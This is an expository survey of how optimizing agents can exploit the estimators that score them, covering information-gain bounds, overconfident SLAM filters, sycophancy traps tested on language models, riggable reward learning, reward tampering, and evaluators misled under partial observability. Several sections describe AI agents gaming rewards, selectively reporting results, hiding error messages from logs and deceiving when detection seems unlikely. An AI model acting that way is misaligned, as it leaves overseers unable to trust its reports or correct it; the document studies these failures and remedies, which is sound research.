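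The direction of the bound matters once an agent maximizes it. Let $I(\xi)$ be the true expected gain from experiment $\xi$. An upper bound has the form $U(\xi) = I(\xi) + \text{gap}(\xi)$, so an optimizer can raise it by finding an experiment with a large gap. The designer must tighten the bound while the agent maximizes it, and these opposed goals make the problem harder. A lower bound has the form $L(\xi) = I(\xi) - \text{gap}(\xi)$. Raising it means finding more information or shrinking the gap, so the same optimization can train the estimator and choose the experiment.

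An agent that maximizes a lower bound on information gain can still choose poorly. If one experiment is worth 3 bits but scores 1.5, and another is worth 2 bits but scores 1.9, the agent picks the second. It learns one bit less than it could have, but its reward does not exceed what it learns. That guarantee holds only on average over samples, and only if the model is correct. Picking the highest of many noisy estimates of a lower bound reintroduces the optimizer's curse. If the bound is computed from the broken test's assumed accuracy, the agent would still be rewarded as if the test were informative.

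Abdulsamad and colleagues measured what happens when a program optimizes a biased, noisy estimate directly. In a regression problem with ten design variables, they compared ordinary gradient optimization with a method that maximizes a cautious lower bound over a distribution of designs. With 16 simulated results per estimate, the ordinary method fell short of the best possible design by 0.327 and the cautious method by 0.077. With 256, the shortfalls were 0.282 and 0.018, so the extra simulated results barely helped the ordinary method. The two methods also search differently, so selection of errors may not explain the whole gap.

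When an estimator has no trusted model and must work from samples alone, there is a limit to how much information it can certify. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, studied methods that report a lower bound on mutual information, which is another name for expected information gain. They required each method to be right at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. From $N$ samples, with $N$ at least 50, such a method will almost always report no more than

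$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

A thousand samples can therefore certify at most about 27 bits, and a million about 47. Certifying 100 bits would take roughly 90 trillion samples.

Samples can miss rare events, which limits how large a divergence a method can reliably report from them. Suppose a method samples from a distribution $q$ to estimate how far another distribution $p$ diverges from it. Now replace $q$ with a mixture that draws from $p$ once in every $N$ draws on average. The divergence of $p$ from the mixture is at most $\ln N$ nats, however different $p$ and $q$ are. But the chance that $N$ samples from the mixture include no draw from $p$ is at least one in four, and in that case they look just like samples from $q$. A method that rarely overstates the divergence for the mixture therefore can't often report more than $\ln N$ for $q$. McAllester and Stratos use a similar argument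 about entropy to extend this reasoning to mutual information.

The limit hardly matters for a yes-or-no question, whose answer carries at most 1 bit, but it does matter for rewards based on how much an agent's behaviour reveals about images or long texts, where the true value may be hundreds of bits. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating such large values by subtracting one estimated entropy from another. This can give realistic numbers, but the result isn't guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the true value, and an optimizer could raise the score by inflating the first estimate.

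### Robots that record information they never received

A robot exploring a building must work out where it is while it draws the map, a task called simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM. The extended Kalman filter, a classic estimator for this task, stores a best estimate of the robot's position, its heading and the surrounding landmarks, along with a covariance matrix that records the uncertainty in each. The geometry involves curves, which the filter approximates with straight lines around its current estimate.

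A robot can use distances and angles to landmarks to work out where things are relative to one another, but not its absolute heading. If someone rotated the whole building with the robot inside, every measurement would stay the same. Without a compass or another outside reference, uncertainty about this overall rotation should never fall.

In the standard filter, the computed uncertainty about the heading does fall, because the filter recalculates its approximation whenever its estimate changes. The effect resembles solving for two unknowns. If every measurement supplied the same equation, infinitely many solutions would remain. Recalculating turns the same relationship into slightly different equations, which together have a single solution. Each measurement therefore adds a little false information about the heading, which builds up over a long run.

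*Affine EKF* (2024) describes how researchers diagnosed the problem. Julier and Uhlmann first showed that the filter understates its uncertainty, even when the vehicle stands still. Bailey and colleagues then found in simulation that more accurate approximations did not fundamentally prevent this. Later work traced the error to the heading, which the approximated equations wrongly treat as observable.

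The false information becomes a control problem when a planner rewards the robot for lowering its uncertainty. *RAVEN* (2026), which presents a mapping system for flying robots, notes in its review of the field that many exploration planners score possible moves by the expected fall in entropy. Such a planner may skip a trip back to a known landmark because the filter already reports low uncertainty, or favour a route along which false information builds up.

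How a planner condenses the covariance matrix into a single score can add another error. When a robot crosses new ground without recognizing any landmarks, its uncertainty about its position must grow. Carrillo (2015), in *On the monotonicity of optimality criteria during exploration in active SLAM*, showed that two common scores, the sum of the variances and the largest variance in any direction, can fall anyway. A robot using either score may then act as if it had become less uncertain when it has not. A third score, based on the volume of the uncertain region, kept rising as it should.

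Rodriguez-Arevalo, Neira and Castellanos (2018), in *On the Importance of Uncertainty Representation in Active SLAM*, found that even the volume score and entropy can fail if the filter describes orientation with absolute roll, pitch and yaw angles. All the scores behaved correctly when the filter represented uncertainty through small differences from the current position. The choice of coordinates can therefore determine whether a robot earns a reward for driving without sensing its surroundings.

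Consistent filters prevent the false information from arising. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) measures errors in a way that respects the building's rotational symmetry, and proves that the resulting filter records no information gain about the overall rotation or position. *Exploiting Symmetries to Design EKFs with Consistency Properties for Navigation and SLAM* (2019) extends this guarantee to a wider class of problems. The designer has to know in advance which quantities the sensors can't reveal and rebuild the filter around them. The proof also doesn't cover other mistakes, such as confusing two similar corridors.

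Held-out checks can catch some of these. A standard statistical test compares a filter's actual errors with its reported uncertainty, but it requires the robot's true position, which is usually available only in simulation or in a specially equipped space. Sansoni and Tosetti (2026) argue in *The SLAM Confidence Trap* that such tests became rare as researchers came to judge systems by the accuracy of their routes on standard datasets. A system can do well on that measure even when its reported uncertainty is badly wrong, and a planner that rewards information gain relies on that uncertainty.

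### A rational learner that stays wrong

In these examples, better data would often expose the error. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) describes a learner whose choices prevent it from collecting such data. The learner answers users who hold false beliefs. It can agree with them, which earns a reward with probability $p_S$ (S for sycophancy), or correct them honestly, which earns one with probability $p_H$.

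The learner's model has a single number, $\theta$. It assumes that agreement earns a reward with probability $\theta$ and honesty with probability $1-\theta$, so it can't represent a world in which users often reward both. If it agrees a fraction $\pi$ of the time, the value of $\theta$ that best fits its experience is

$$\theta^* = \pi p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H).$$

It agrees when $\theta^*$ is above 0.5 and is honest when $\theta^*$ is below 0.5.

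Suppose users reward honesty 90% of the time and agreement 60% of the time. A learner that always agrees settles on $\theta^* = 0.6$. It then estimates that honesty would be rewarded only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing and never gets the data that would correct this estimate. A learner that starts out honest settles on $\theta^* = 0.1$ and stays honest. Each learner's behavior is optimal under its own estimate, so neither changes.

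If users reward each action less than half the time, the learner settles on neither. Whichever action it takes does badly, which makes the other look good, so it keeps switching. Honesty is the only lasting outcome when $p_H > 0.5 > p_S$. A learner with a correct model would settle on honesty whenever $p_H > p_S$.

An information-gain bonus computed from the same model would not get the learner to try honesty. Under that model, honesty and agreeing provide equally good evidence about $\theta$, so they earn the same bonus. Giving each action its own reward probability in the model would fix this, because the untried action would then look informative.

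Splitting the trials evenly between the two actions also helps, even if the model stays wrong. Then $\theta^* = 0.5 + (p_S - p_H)/2$, which is below 0.5 exactly when honesty is better. But the learner must keep estimating $\theta$ from those trials alone, and half of them use the worse action.

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, without retraining them. Each model chose between agreeing and correcting 50 times in a row, with its last ten choices and rewards in the prompt. The models were reliably honest when honesty usually earned a reward and agreement usually did not. Results varied more when both actions were often rewarded, and the models switched most often when both were rarely rewarded. These results match the theory, but a simpler rule of repeating an action after a reward and switching after a failure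 would also produce them. The experiment doesn't establish that the models held the one-number belief.

A second experiment concerned the risk of being caught deceiving. Models earned 100 points for successful deception, lost 100 if detected and earned 10 for honesty, so deception had a higher expected score than honesty only if the chance of detection was below 45%. Models led by their prompts to assume a very low risk kept deceiving even when detection was nearly certain, while those led to assume a very high risk stayed honest.

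Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should limit which beliefs a learner can hold, so that no evidence could make a dangerous action look worthwhile. But the limits would also prevent an agent from learning that an action it wrongly considers dangerous is safe. In the experiment, the pessimistic models held to their choice even when the chance of detection was zero. The prompts supplied the models' beliefs, so the results may partly show models following instructions.

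## Theory: agents that can influence the observer who scores them

An observer initially gives a yes-or-no claim a probability of 0.5 and relies on an agent for test results. Each test is right 80% of the time, and the observer treats every reported result as if the agent had run one test and passed on whatever came out. But the agent repeats the test until it has three favorable results, then reports only those three.

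Each favorable result multiplies the observer's odds by four. Three of them raise the odds to 64 to 1 and the belief to 64/65, or about 0.985, which lowers the observer's entropy by about 0.89 bits. The same report would have arrived if the claim were false, after an average of 15 tests instead of 3.75. An observer who knew the reporting rule would stay at 0.5, because the report is certain to come whether the claim is true or false.

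An agent that runs three tests and honestly reports all of them lowers this observer's entropy by only 0.59 bits on average, because the results often conflict. An information-gain reward computed from the observer's belief is therefore higher for the report that contains no information.

The observer lacks only the number of tests. If the agent ran $n$ tests to get three favorable results, the correct odds for the claim are $4^{6-n}$ to 1. Three out of three gives odds of 64 to 1 for the claim, three out of six leaves the observer at a probability of 0.5, and three out of nine gives odds of 64 to 1 against the claim.

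How badly the observer is misled also depends on what the agent wants. If the agent cares only about the observer's certainty and would rather run fewer tests, it will report whichever answer gets three supporting results first. That report is right 94% of the time, so an observer who is 98.5% sure is only slightly overconfident. If the agent has a reason to prefer "yes", its report becomes worthless.

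### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that have such a reason. These agents must learn what their goal is while pursuing it. In the running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so it carries a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine, and the child gets more reward by asking whichever parent will say "banker". The estimator here is the procedure that turns answers into a goal.

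Let $h$ be the full history of the agent's actions and observations, and let $R$ be a possible reward function. A learning process assigns each $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h)$. Let $\mu$ be an environment, here a complete account of what each parent would answer.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone settles which reward function is right, and learning consists of working out which environment the agent is in:

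$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

It is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy $\pi$ makes no difference to the average result. That is, the sum

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

has the same value for every policy, both at the start and from any later point. Otherwise the process is riggable. The probabilities are the agent's own, so the same questions to the same parents can fall into different classes depending on what the child expects.

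| What the child expects | Uninfluenceable? | Unriggable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent independently says either career with even odds | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

When the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact. When their answers are independent, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't change that chance. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides the career. In the last row, the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

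Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because averaging the first formula over histories leaves $\sum_\mu P(\mu)P(R\mid\mu)$, which doesn't depend on the policy. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the designer may enlarge the set of environments, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average rewards, and so the same best policy.

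The substitute can look strange. Suppose the parents answer independently. If both would answer "banker", the right goal under the substitute is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. If they would disagree, it is half of each reward. A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know the father's answer, and the average of these two goals is exactly the banker's reward. The equivalence therefore holds on average, and the agent may still have a choice that nobody wanted it to have.

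A chess example shows how much that choice can matter. A coin decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

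### Comparison with the Bayesian rule

The unriggable condition resembles the rule that a Bayesian estimator's expected later belief equals its present belief, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that the expected reward function forms a martingale. But the Bayesian rule takes the agent's policy as known and averages over the estimator's own predictions, while unriggability compares one policy with another and averages over the agent's predictions. One condition can hold without the other when the agent knows something the estimator doesn't, such as its own reporting rule. In the opening example, the observer's belief stays at 0.5 if the agent is silent and rises to 0.985 if the agent reports selectively, so the process is riggable even though the observer makes no arithmetic error in applying Bayes' rule.

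Even an honest test can fail the condition. An agent that already knows the answer expects a test to move the observer's belief toward that answer, so it can shift the expected belief by choosing whether to test. This is harmless when the agent wants the observer to learn the truth, but it can also use what it knows to decide when to avoid testing.

An agent can also game a certainty reward while keeping the observer's average belief steady. Suppose the agent flips a coin and then collects three results that favor whichever answer the coin picked. The observer ends at 0.985 or 0.015 with equal probability, so the average belief is still 0.5. Entropy falls by 0.89 bits every time, yet the observer is wrong half the time. The upward and downward shifts cancel in the average belief, but each one raises certainty. Uninfluenceability would exclude this scheme because it requires facts about the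 world to determine the belief, whatever the agent reports.

### Giving up reward to steer the result

An agent with a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss to get the conclusion it wants. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the score by 1 point whatever the career. Asking the father is better by both standards, 10 to 9 by the banker's and 1 to 0 by the doctor's. The child asks the mother anyway, because it then adopts the banker's standard and scores 9, whereas after asking the father it would adopt the doctor's standard and score 1.

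Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also prove that for any riggable process, a designer could keep the learning rule, change which rewards its conclusions stand for, and get an agent that makes such a sacrifice.

They then trained simple agents in a grid of twelve squares, with money on one square, a stethoscope on another and a parent on each side. The agents lost 0.1 points with every step. The comparison agent used a fixed standard, under which the mother's answer was correct.

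| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent did | Score by its own standard | Score by the mother's standard | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, even odds | Asked the father, who was closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

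In the first row, the agent lost 0.4 points by asking the mother a question whose answer it could already predict, because the learning process counted her answer only after she gave it. In the second row, the agent avoided learning by asking neither parent, because an answer would have made the money worthless. Until a parent answered, its goal stayed an even mixture of the two careers, under which the money was worth 5 points. An agent can therefore gain by keeping an estimator uncertain as well as by making it confident.

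### Scoring by what would have happened

The comparison agent used a remedy that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with an agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. That agent can write in the envelope itself. The remedy is to tell it instead to maximize the reward that someone *would* have written if nobody had switched it on. It then gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because its own note is no evidence of what would have been written in that case.

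Formally, the designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$ and takes the conclusion that the learning process would have reached if the agent had followed it:

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h).$$

The default for the observer might be to run one test and report the result, whatever it is. The designer would then compute the reward from the belief that this test would have produced, so collecting three favorable results would no longer increase it.

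Someone has to choose the default policy, and that choice involves a judgement. In the grid, the mother's answer was correct only because the default policy walked to the mother. Someone also has to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can apply. All of this has to be settled in advance, because Armstrong and colleagues expect that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. That is difficult because designers often learn what they want by watching an agent get it wrong.

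### Tracing incentives through causal diagrams

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a causal influence diagram of the agent's situation to find such incentives before training. Squares are the agent's decisions, circles are other variables and diamonds are rewards. Solid arrows show causes, and dotted arrows into a square show what the agent can see when it decides.

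An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward. Such a chain makes the incentive possible but not certain, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another. If every chain from the variable to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative.

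In the selective-report example, the decision to report affects the observer's belief, which affects the reward, with no later decision by the agent in between. The agent may therefore have a reason to push the belief in any direction. If the agent were instead rewarded for acting correctly on the claim, and used the reports only as its own evidence, the reports would affect its reward only through a later decision, and the agent would benefit from accurate reports.

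Everitt and colleagues apply this idea to learning from people. In what they call direct learning, the reward depends on what the user really wants, which the agent can't alter, and the user's feedback is only evidence about it. If the feedback has no other effect on the world, reveals nothing else and doesn't enter the reward, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to learn more from it. Their example is a grid in which the agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward for rocks. A direct learner goes to the user for correction as soon as it can and ignores a source it knows is unreliable.

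An agent that seeks more information might interrogate the user by force. Nobody observes what the user really wants, so the agent also can't learn from data how feedback relates to it, and the designer has to specify that relationship. Designers often assume that the user acts more or less rationally toward the goal, but this doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with. If the designer specifies the relationship wrongly, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

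The counterfactual remedy does not need that specification if the agent can learn how people give feedback and predict what they would have said under the default policy. But it too can lead an agent to ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the default policy. Both methods can take a lot of computation.

### A trained controller against a fixed estimator

Whether rigging is likely depends on how the estimator and the agent relate during training. Suppose the estimator uses a fixed rule to infer what a person wants, and the agent learns to maximize the score the estimator gives at the end. The agent may learn much about the world that the estimator doesn't take into account. If the estimator treats requests as preferences, the agent can give the person an addictive drug, wait for them to ask for more, and earn an easy reward by supplying it.

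A single Bayesian reasoner couldn't do this to itself, because it can't expect its own belief to move in a chosen direction. The controller can do it only because the estimator is badly calibrated or lacks information the controller has. The obvious response is to combine the two. In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, one system maximizes expected reward while uncertain about what the person wants. When it interprets the person's behavior, it accounts for how its own actions influenced that behavior. Everitt and colleagues classify this design as direct learning. In the opening example, the corresponding observer is the one who knows the reporting rule and stays at 0.5.

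This answer removes the incentive to trick the estimator, but a wrong model of people can still cause the same harm. If the model always treats a request as evidence of a lasting preference, the system may offer the drug as an experiment and infer from the requests that follow that the person likes it. The person then ends up with the drug even though no part of the system has deceived another. The disagreement is therefore about whether a designer can write a model of people that stays accurate after an agent has influenced them. In most current training, designers don't try to write one. They train the policy against a human evaluator or a frozen judge model, which serves as the fixed estimator.

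### Rewards based on the agent's own belief

Another way to stop an agent from gaining reward by influencing an observer is to score the agent's own beliefs. Everitt and colleagues test Hibbard's proposal of this kind on an agent that can stick fake diamonds on its camera lens. The original reward counts diamonds seen in a goal area, so the agent can earn the most by covering its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal.

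A belief-based reward would instead count the diamonds the agent believes are there. The agent's observations would matter only as evidence for that belief. To predict its future observations well, an agent has to keep track of which diamonds are fake, because the fakes move with the camera and can come off, while the real ones stay where they are. The belief also summarizes a long history and contains everything the agent uses to plan, so the reward function has less information to process.

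One objection to rewards based on an agent's beliefs is that they depend on decoding those beliefs correctly. An agent's predictive model might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), then store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9) after retraining. A reward function written for the old encoding would then encourage the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to protect its predictive model from change, including useful training.

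Everitt and colleagues show that an agent lacks this reason if it plans as though its current model will choose all its future actions. Their argument assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Even then, an agent may still find beliefs that the reward function scores incorrectly. The belief also can't contain anything missing from the agent's history, so if no observation ever reveals whether the task is done, the reward can't depend on whether it is.

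The proposal scores the content of the belief about the task. It doesn't support a reward for certainty, which an agent can still raise by making its surroundings predictable. It also doesn't apply to a human observer, who can't tell which diamonds are stickers.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Human evaluators usually state a preference rather than a level of confidence, but their preference depends on what they believe happened. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two examples of an agent's behavior, and training makes the preferred kind more common. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what this training produces when the evaluator sees only part of the behavior.

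Let $s$ be the full sequence of events, with true value $G(s)$, and let $o(s)$ be what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator holds a belief $B(s'\mid o)$ about what the full events might have been. How good the events look is then

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

The evaluator tends to choose the example with the higher $G_{\text{obs}}$, and does so more consistently when the gap is larger. A training method that assumes the evaluator saw everything will maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of $J$, the average of the true value.

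In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs software while an evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. An evaluator who finds nothing in the log about one package can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose that skipping is worth 0, a visible failure −1 and a hidden failure −3. If the evaluator gives a probability of 0.1 to a hidden failure, they value the silent log at −0.3, which is better than the −1 for a visible error. Training then favors hiding the error. Showing the error scores higher only if the evaluator puts the probability above one third. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on their own version of this example, the switch between hiding and showing errors came exactly where the theory predicted.

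They call this failure *deceptive inflation*. Compared with a reference policy, the agent makes the evaluator overestimate its behavior more on average and scores higher on $J_{\text{obs}}$. The definition does not depend on whether the agent intends to deceive.

The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the agent reduces the evaluator's underestimation but also reduces true value. In the example, a successful installation produces no message by default, and the agent can switch on a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator is too suspicious of silence, the agent will learn to produce the log every time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

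If the same events always look the same to the evaluator, at least one of the two failures must occur whenever this training settles on a policy that is not truly the best. For any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals $J_{\text{obs}}-J$. The policy that training picks looks at least as good as the truly best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have higher average overestimation than the best policy, lower average underestimation, or both.

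If an evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment, overestimates and underestimates would cancel on average, so that $J_{\text{obs}}=J$ and the problem would not arise. This evaluator corresponds to the observer who knows the reporting rule. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions about the evaluator unrealistic.

Without that, sometimes no preference the evaluator could have between observations would make training select the best action. Suppose the best action usually leads to an excellent outcome that looks identical to a mediocre one, and occasionally leads to a third outcome that looks different. If the evaluator prefers the shared appearance, training selects the action that reliably gives the mediocre outcome. If the evaluator prefers the third outcome, training selects the action that always leads there.

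The model assumes that what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. So it doesn't cover one of the simplest ways to create a false belief, such as when an AI that manages someone's assets falsely tells the owner that they are growing.

### Modeling the evaluator's beliefs

A designer who knows what the evaluator believed can draw a better conclusion from the same feedback. In the earlier example, the evaluator rates the silent log at −0.3. If the designer knows that skipping is worth 0 and that the evaluator gave a hidden failure a probability of 0.1, they can work out that a hidden failure is worth −0.3/0.1 = −3, so the agent should show its errors.

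Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four simulated cases. Training that used the evaluator's belief found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was compatible with several sets of values.

Such ambiguity can remain even when the designer knows the evaluator's belief exactly. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the feedback reveals only an average of the values of the two cases. The designer could infer that success with hidden errors is extremely valuable, and the agent would again learn to hide them. In general, the designer can't use the feedback to rule out any change in values that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation.

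A wrong belief model distorts the inferred values. If the designer in the log example assumed a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, a hidden failure would seem to be worth −0.6. That is better than a visible failure, so the agent would hide its errors after all. Lang and colleagues prove that if the correct belief model leaves no ambiguity, small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. But an error of two percentage points can have a large effect when the true probability is low. If the evaluator suspected a hidden failure with a probability of 0.01 and the designer assumed 0.03, the inferred value of a hidden failure would rise from −3 to −1.

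No designer could write down a person's probabilities for every possible sequence of events, and people probably don't have them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security flaw. The true value of a behavior is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about it. The evaluator's rating uses the same weights but applies them to the features the evaluator believes are present.

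An early robotics experiment shows why it helps to model what evaluators believe. Evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, but they approved because it looked like a grasp. A designer who knows what the evaluators believed can credit grasping instead of hovering. If the designer wrongly models the evaluators as able to see the gap between the hand and the ball, hovering gets the credit again.

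The method requires the designer to know which features matter to the evaluator, how strongly each is present in the agent's actual behavior, and how strongly the evaluator believes each is present in every observation. Any known limits on the evaluator's values also help. The designer can then infer how much the evaluator values each feature from the evaluator's ratings, if the feature combinations the evaluator perceives are varied enough to reconstruct every combination that can actually occur.

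Lang and Forré illustrate the condition with an evaluator of computer code who misses a security flaw. If the evaluator never notices a flaw, the ratings can't show whether the evaluator hates flaws or likes them. One more example, in which the evaluator does notice a flaw, resolves this. If the evaluator rates otherwise identical code 1 when no flaw is visible and −4 when one is, the flaw is worth −5, and the designer can apply that penalty to the code whose flaw the evaluator missed. The evaluator doesn't have to notice every problem, but must notice each kind at least sometimes.

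The designer can also replace the exact model with a richer one, if the richer one can express every pattern of values and ratings that the true model can. Lang and Forré call this *covering*. They suggest taking both the true and the believed features from the internal activity of a large AI model. The true features would come from applying the model to the agent's full behavior. The model would need the evaluator's blind spots to supply the believed features, so they propose prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier and less capable version. If the evaluator is limited only by missing information, the same model could be given only what the evaluator saw.

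Lang and Forré describe this imitation of human beliefs as the most speculative part of the plan, and they ran no experiments on it. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing its internal features in the same way. An older version of a model may also miss different things than people do. The guarantee for covering models assumes an exact fit, and Lang and Forré leave the question of how much error the method can tolerate to later work.

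The model of the agent's true behavior has to be right as well. Knowing that an observer trusts a selective report explains how the observer reached 98.5%, but not whether the claim is true. To determine that, the designer needs another source, which in hard cases must be a system that understands the agent's work better than the evaluator does. A policy trained on values inferred with that system's help can exploit the system's mistakes, just as it would have exploited the evaluator's.

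## Philosophical argument: the dark room problem

Predictive processing theories hold that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and works to reduce the errors. It can do this by revising its picture of the world or by acting to make the predictions come true. The most ambitious of these theories is neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which extends the idea to all living things. Critics ask why a creature built this way doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay there. The debate that followed is about how much an objective like "avoid surprise" explains by itself, and how much depends on the expectations a theorist gives the creature.

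### Surprise and free energy

"Surprise" here means surprisal, measured in nats. A creature usually can't compute it, because that would mean adding up the probability of its sensations under every possible state of the world. Free energy gets around this. It equals

$$F = -\ln p(o) + D\big(Q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid o)\big),$$

where $o$ is the observation, $x$ is the hidden state of the world behind it, $p$ is the creature's model and $Q$ is its belief about $x$. The creature can compute the total from its model and its belief without knowing either part separately. Since a divergence is never negative, free energy is never less than surprisal. An observation with a probability of 0.2 has a surprisal of 1.61 nats, and its free energy is also 1.61 if the creature's belief about the cause is exactly the one Bayes' rule would give. Any other belief makes it higher.

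Perception lowers free energy by improving the belief, and action lowers it by bringing about observations that are likely under the model. Both look easy in an empty room. The mathematician David Mumford remarked on this in 1992, comparing a cortex that predicts the world perfectly to Nirvana. As Klein notes in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Mumford did not mean this as an objection.

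### Surprising to whom?

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the dispute as a three-way conversation. Thornton, speaking as an information theorist, begins by arguing that surprise depends on interpretation. A spectator who expects football but sees the players running around the edge of the pitch can become less surprised by deciding that this is an athletics meeting. If a theorist may give a creature any interpretation, no behaviour counts against the theory. But if the creature can use only the raw frequencies of its sensations, it should shut those sensations out and head for the nearest dark room.

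Friston replied that the objection confuses two quantities. The entropy of the sensations, $H(s)$, is low in a dark room, but their average surprise relative to the creature's model, which Friston writes as $H(s\mid m)$, can still be high. A creature whose model predicts a rich, changing world will find the room surprising and leave, while animals that evolved in caves will stay. Friston granted that this makes the claim partly true by definition ("the tautology here is deliberate") and compared it to fitness in evolutionary theory.

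Thornton then imagined four robots built to film a football match. All four minimize surprise and have a pink blob in one corner of the picture.

- The robot that expects solid objects in ordinary light moves around to sharpen the blob's outline and crashes into a barrier.
- The robot that expects images made of blobs does nothing.
- The robot that expects texture wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag.
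- The robot that understands football recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

Friston answered that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, wasn't convinced, since many species share a woodland and someone has to specify which task and what period the average covers. Another possible difficulty is that the robot that expects blobs is hardly surprised at all, so it does very well by its own measure and fails only by the standard of someone who wanted a film of the match.

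### Hunger is easy to predict

Everyone agrees that a hungry creature would leave the dark room, but hunger doesn't explain why reducing prediction error would make it leave, because getting hungry there is highly predictable. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, quote Klein's version of the point, in which someone lying with eyes shut correctly predicts getting hungrier and hungrier and then dying.

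Suppose the creature predicts that it will drink, but it isn't drinking. It can remove the error by finding water or by changing the prediction, which is usually less work. A theorist could make the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" immune to evidence, so that drinking is the only way to remove the error. But thirsty people go without water when it is contaminated, or when they are fasting or on hunger strike. The theorist would then have to explain where these exceptions come from, and with enough of them the prediction only describes what people do. Klein concludes that solutions of this kind are either empirically inadequate or too complex to compute.

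Sun and Firestone accept that a creature that predicts it won't linger in dark rooms has a reason to leave one, but they worry that the same kind of answer could explain any behaviour. It could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. They compare this to the psychologist B.F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcing" either describes such behaviour falsely or applies to all behaviour. Sun and Firestone think the same objection applies to explanations based on self-prediction.

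### Built-in optimism

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that successful creatures have to be optimists. A body keeps expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, and that expectation drives the search for food. Whether an expectation drives action or gives way to evidence depends on its precision, the confidence the brain places in it. In a hunger striker, a political expectation temporarily has more precision than the bodily ones. A child who thinks of herself as a maths whiz and then does badly may lower her expectations instead of studying harder. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that traditional psychology is no less circular when it explains charity by a desire to be charitable.

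In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone respond by adding a thermostat and a drip that supplies the right nutrients to the dark room, so that every bodily expectation comes true. It still seems unlikely that anyone would stay. The optimist can add expectations of seeing friends and going on hikes, but an ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation. What counts as optimistic depends on what the person wants, so the explanation relies on desires, which the theory was supposed to do without.

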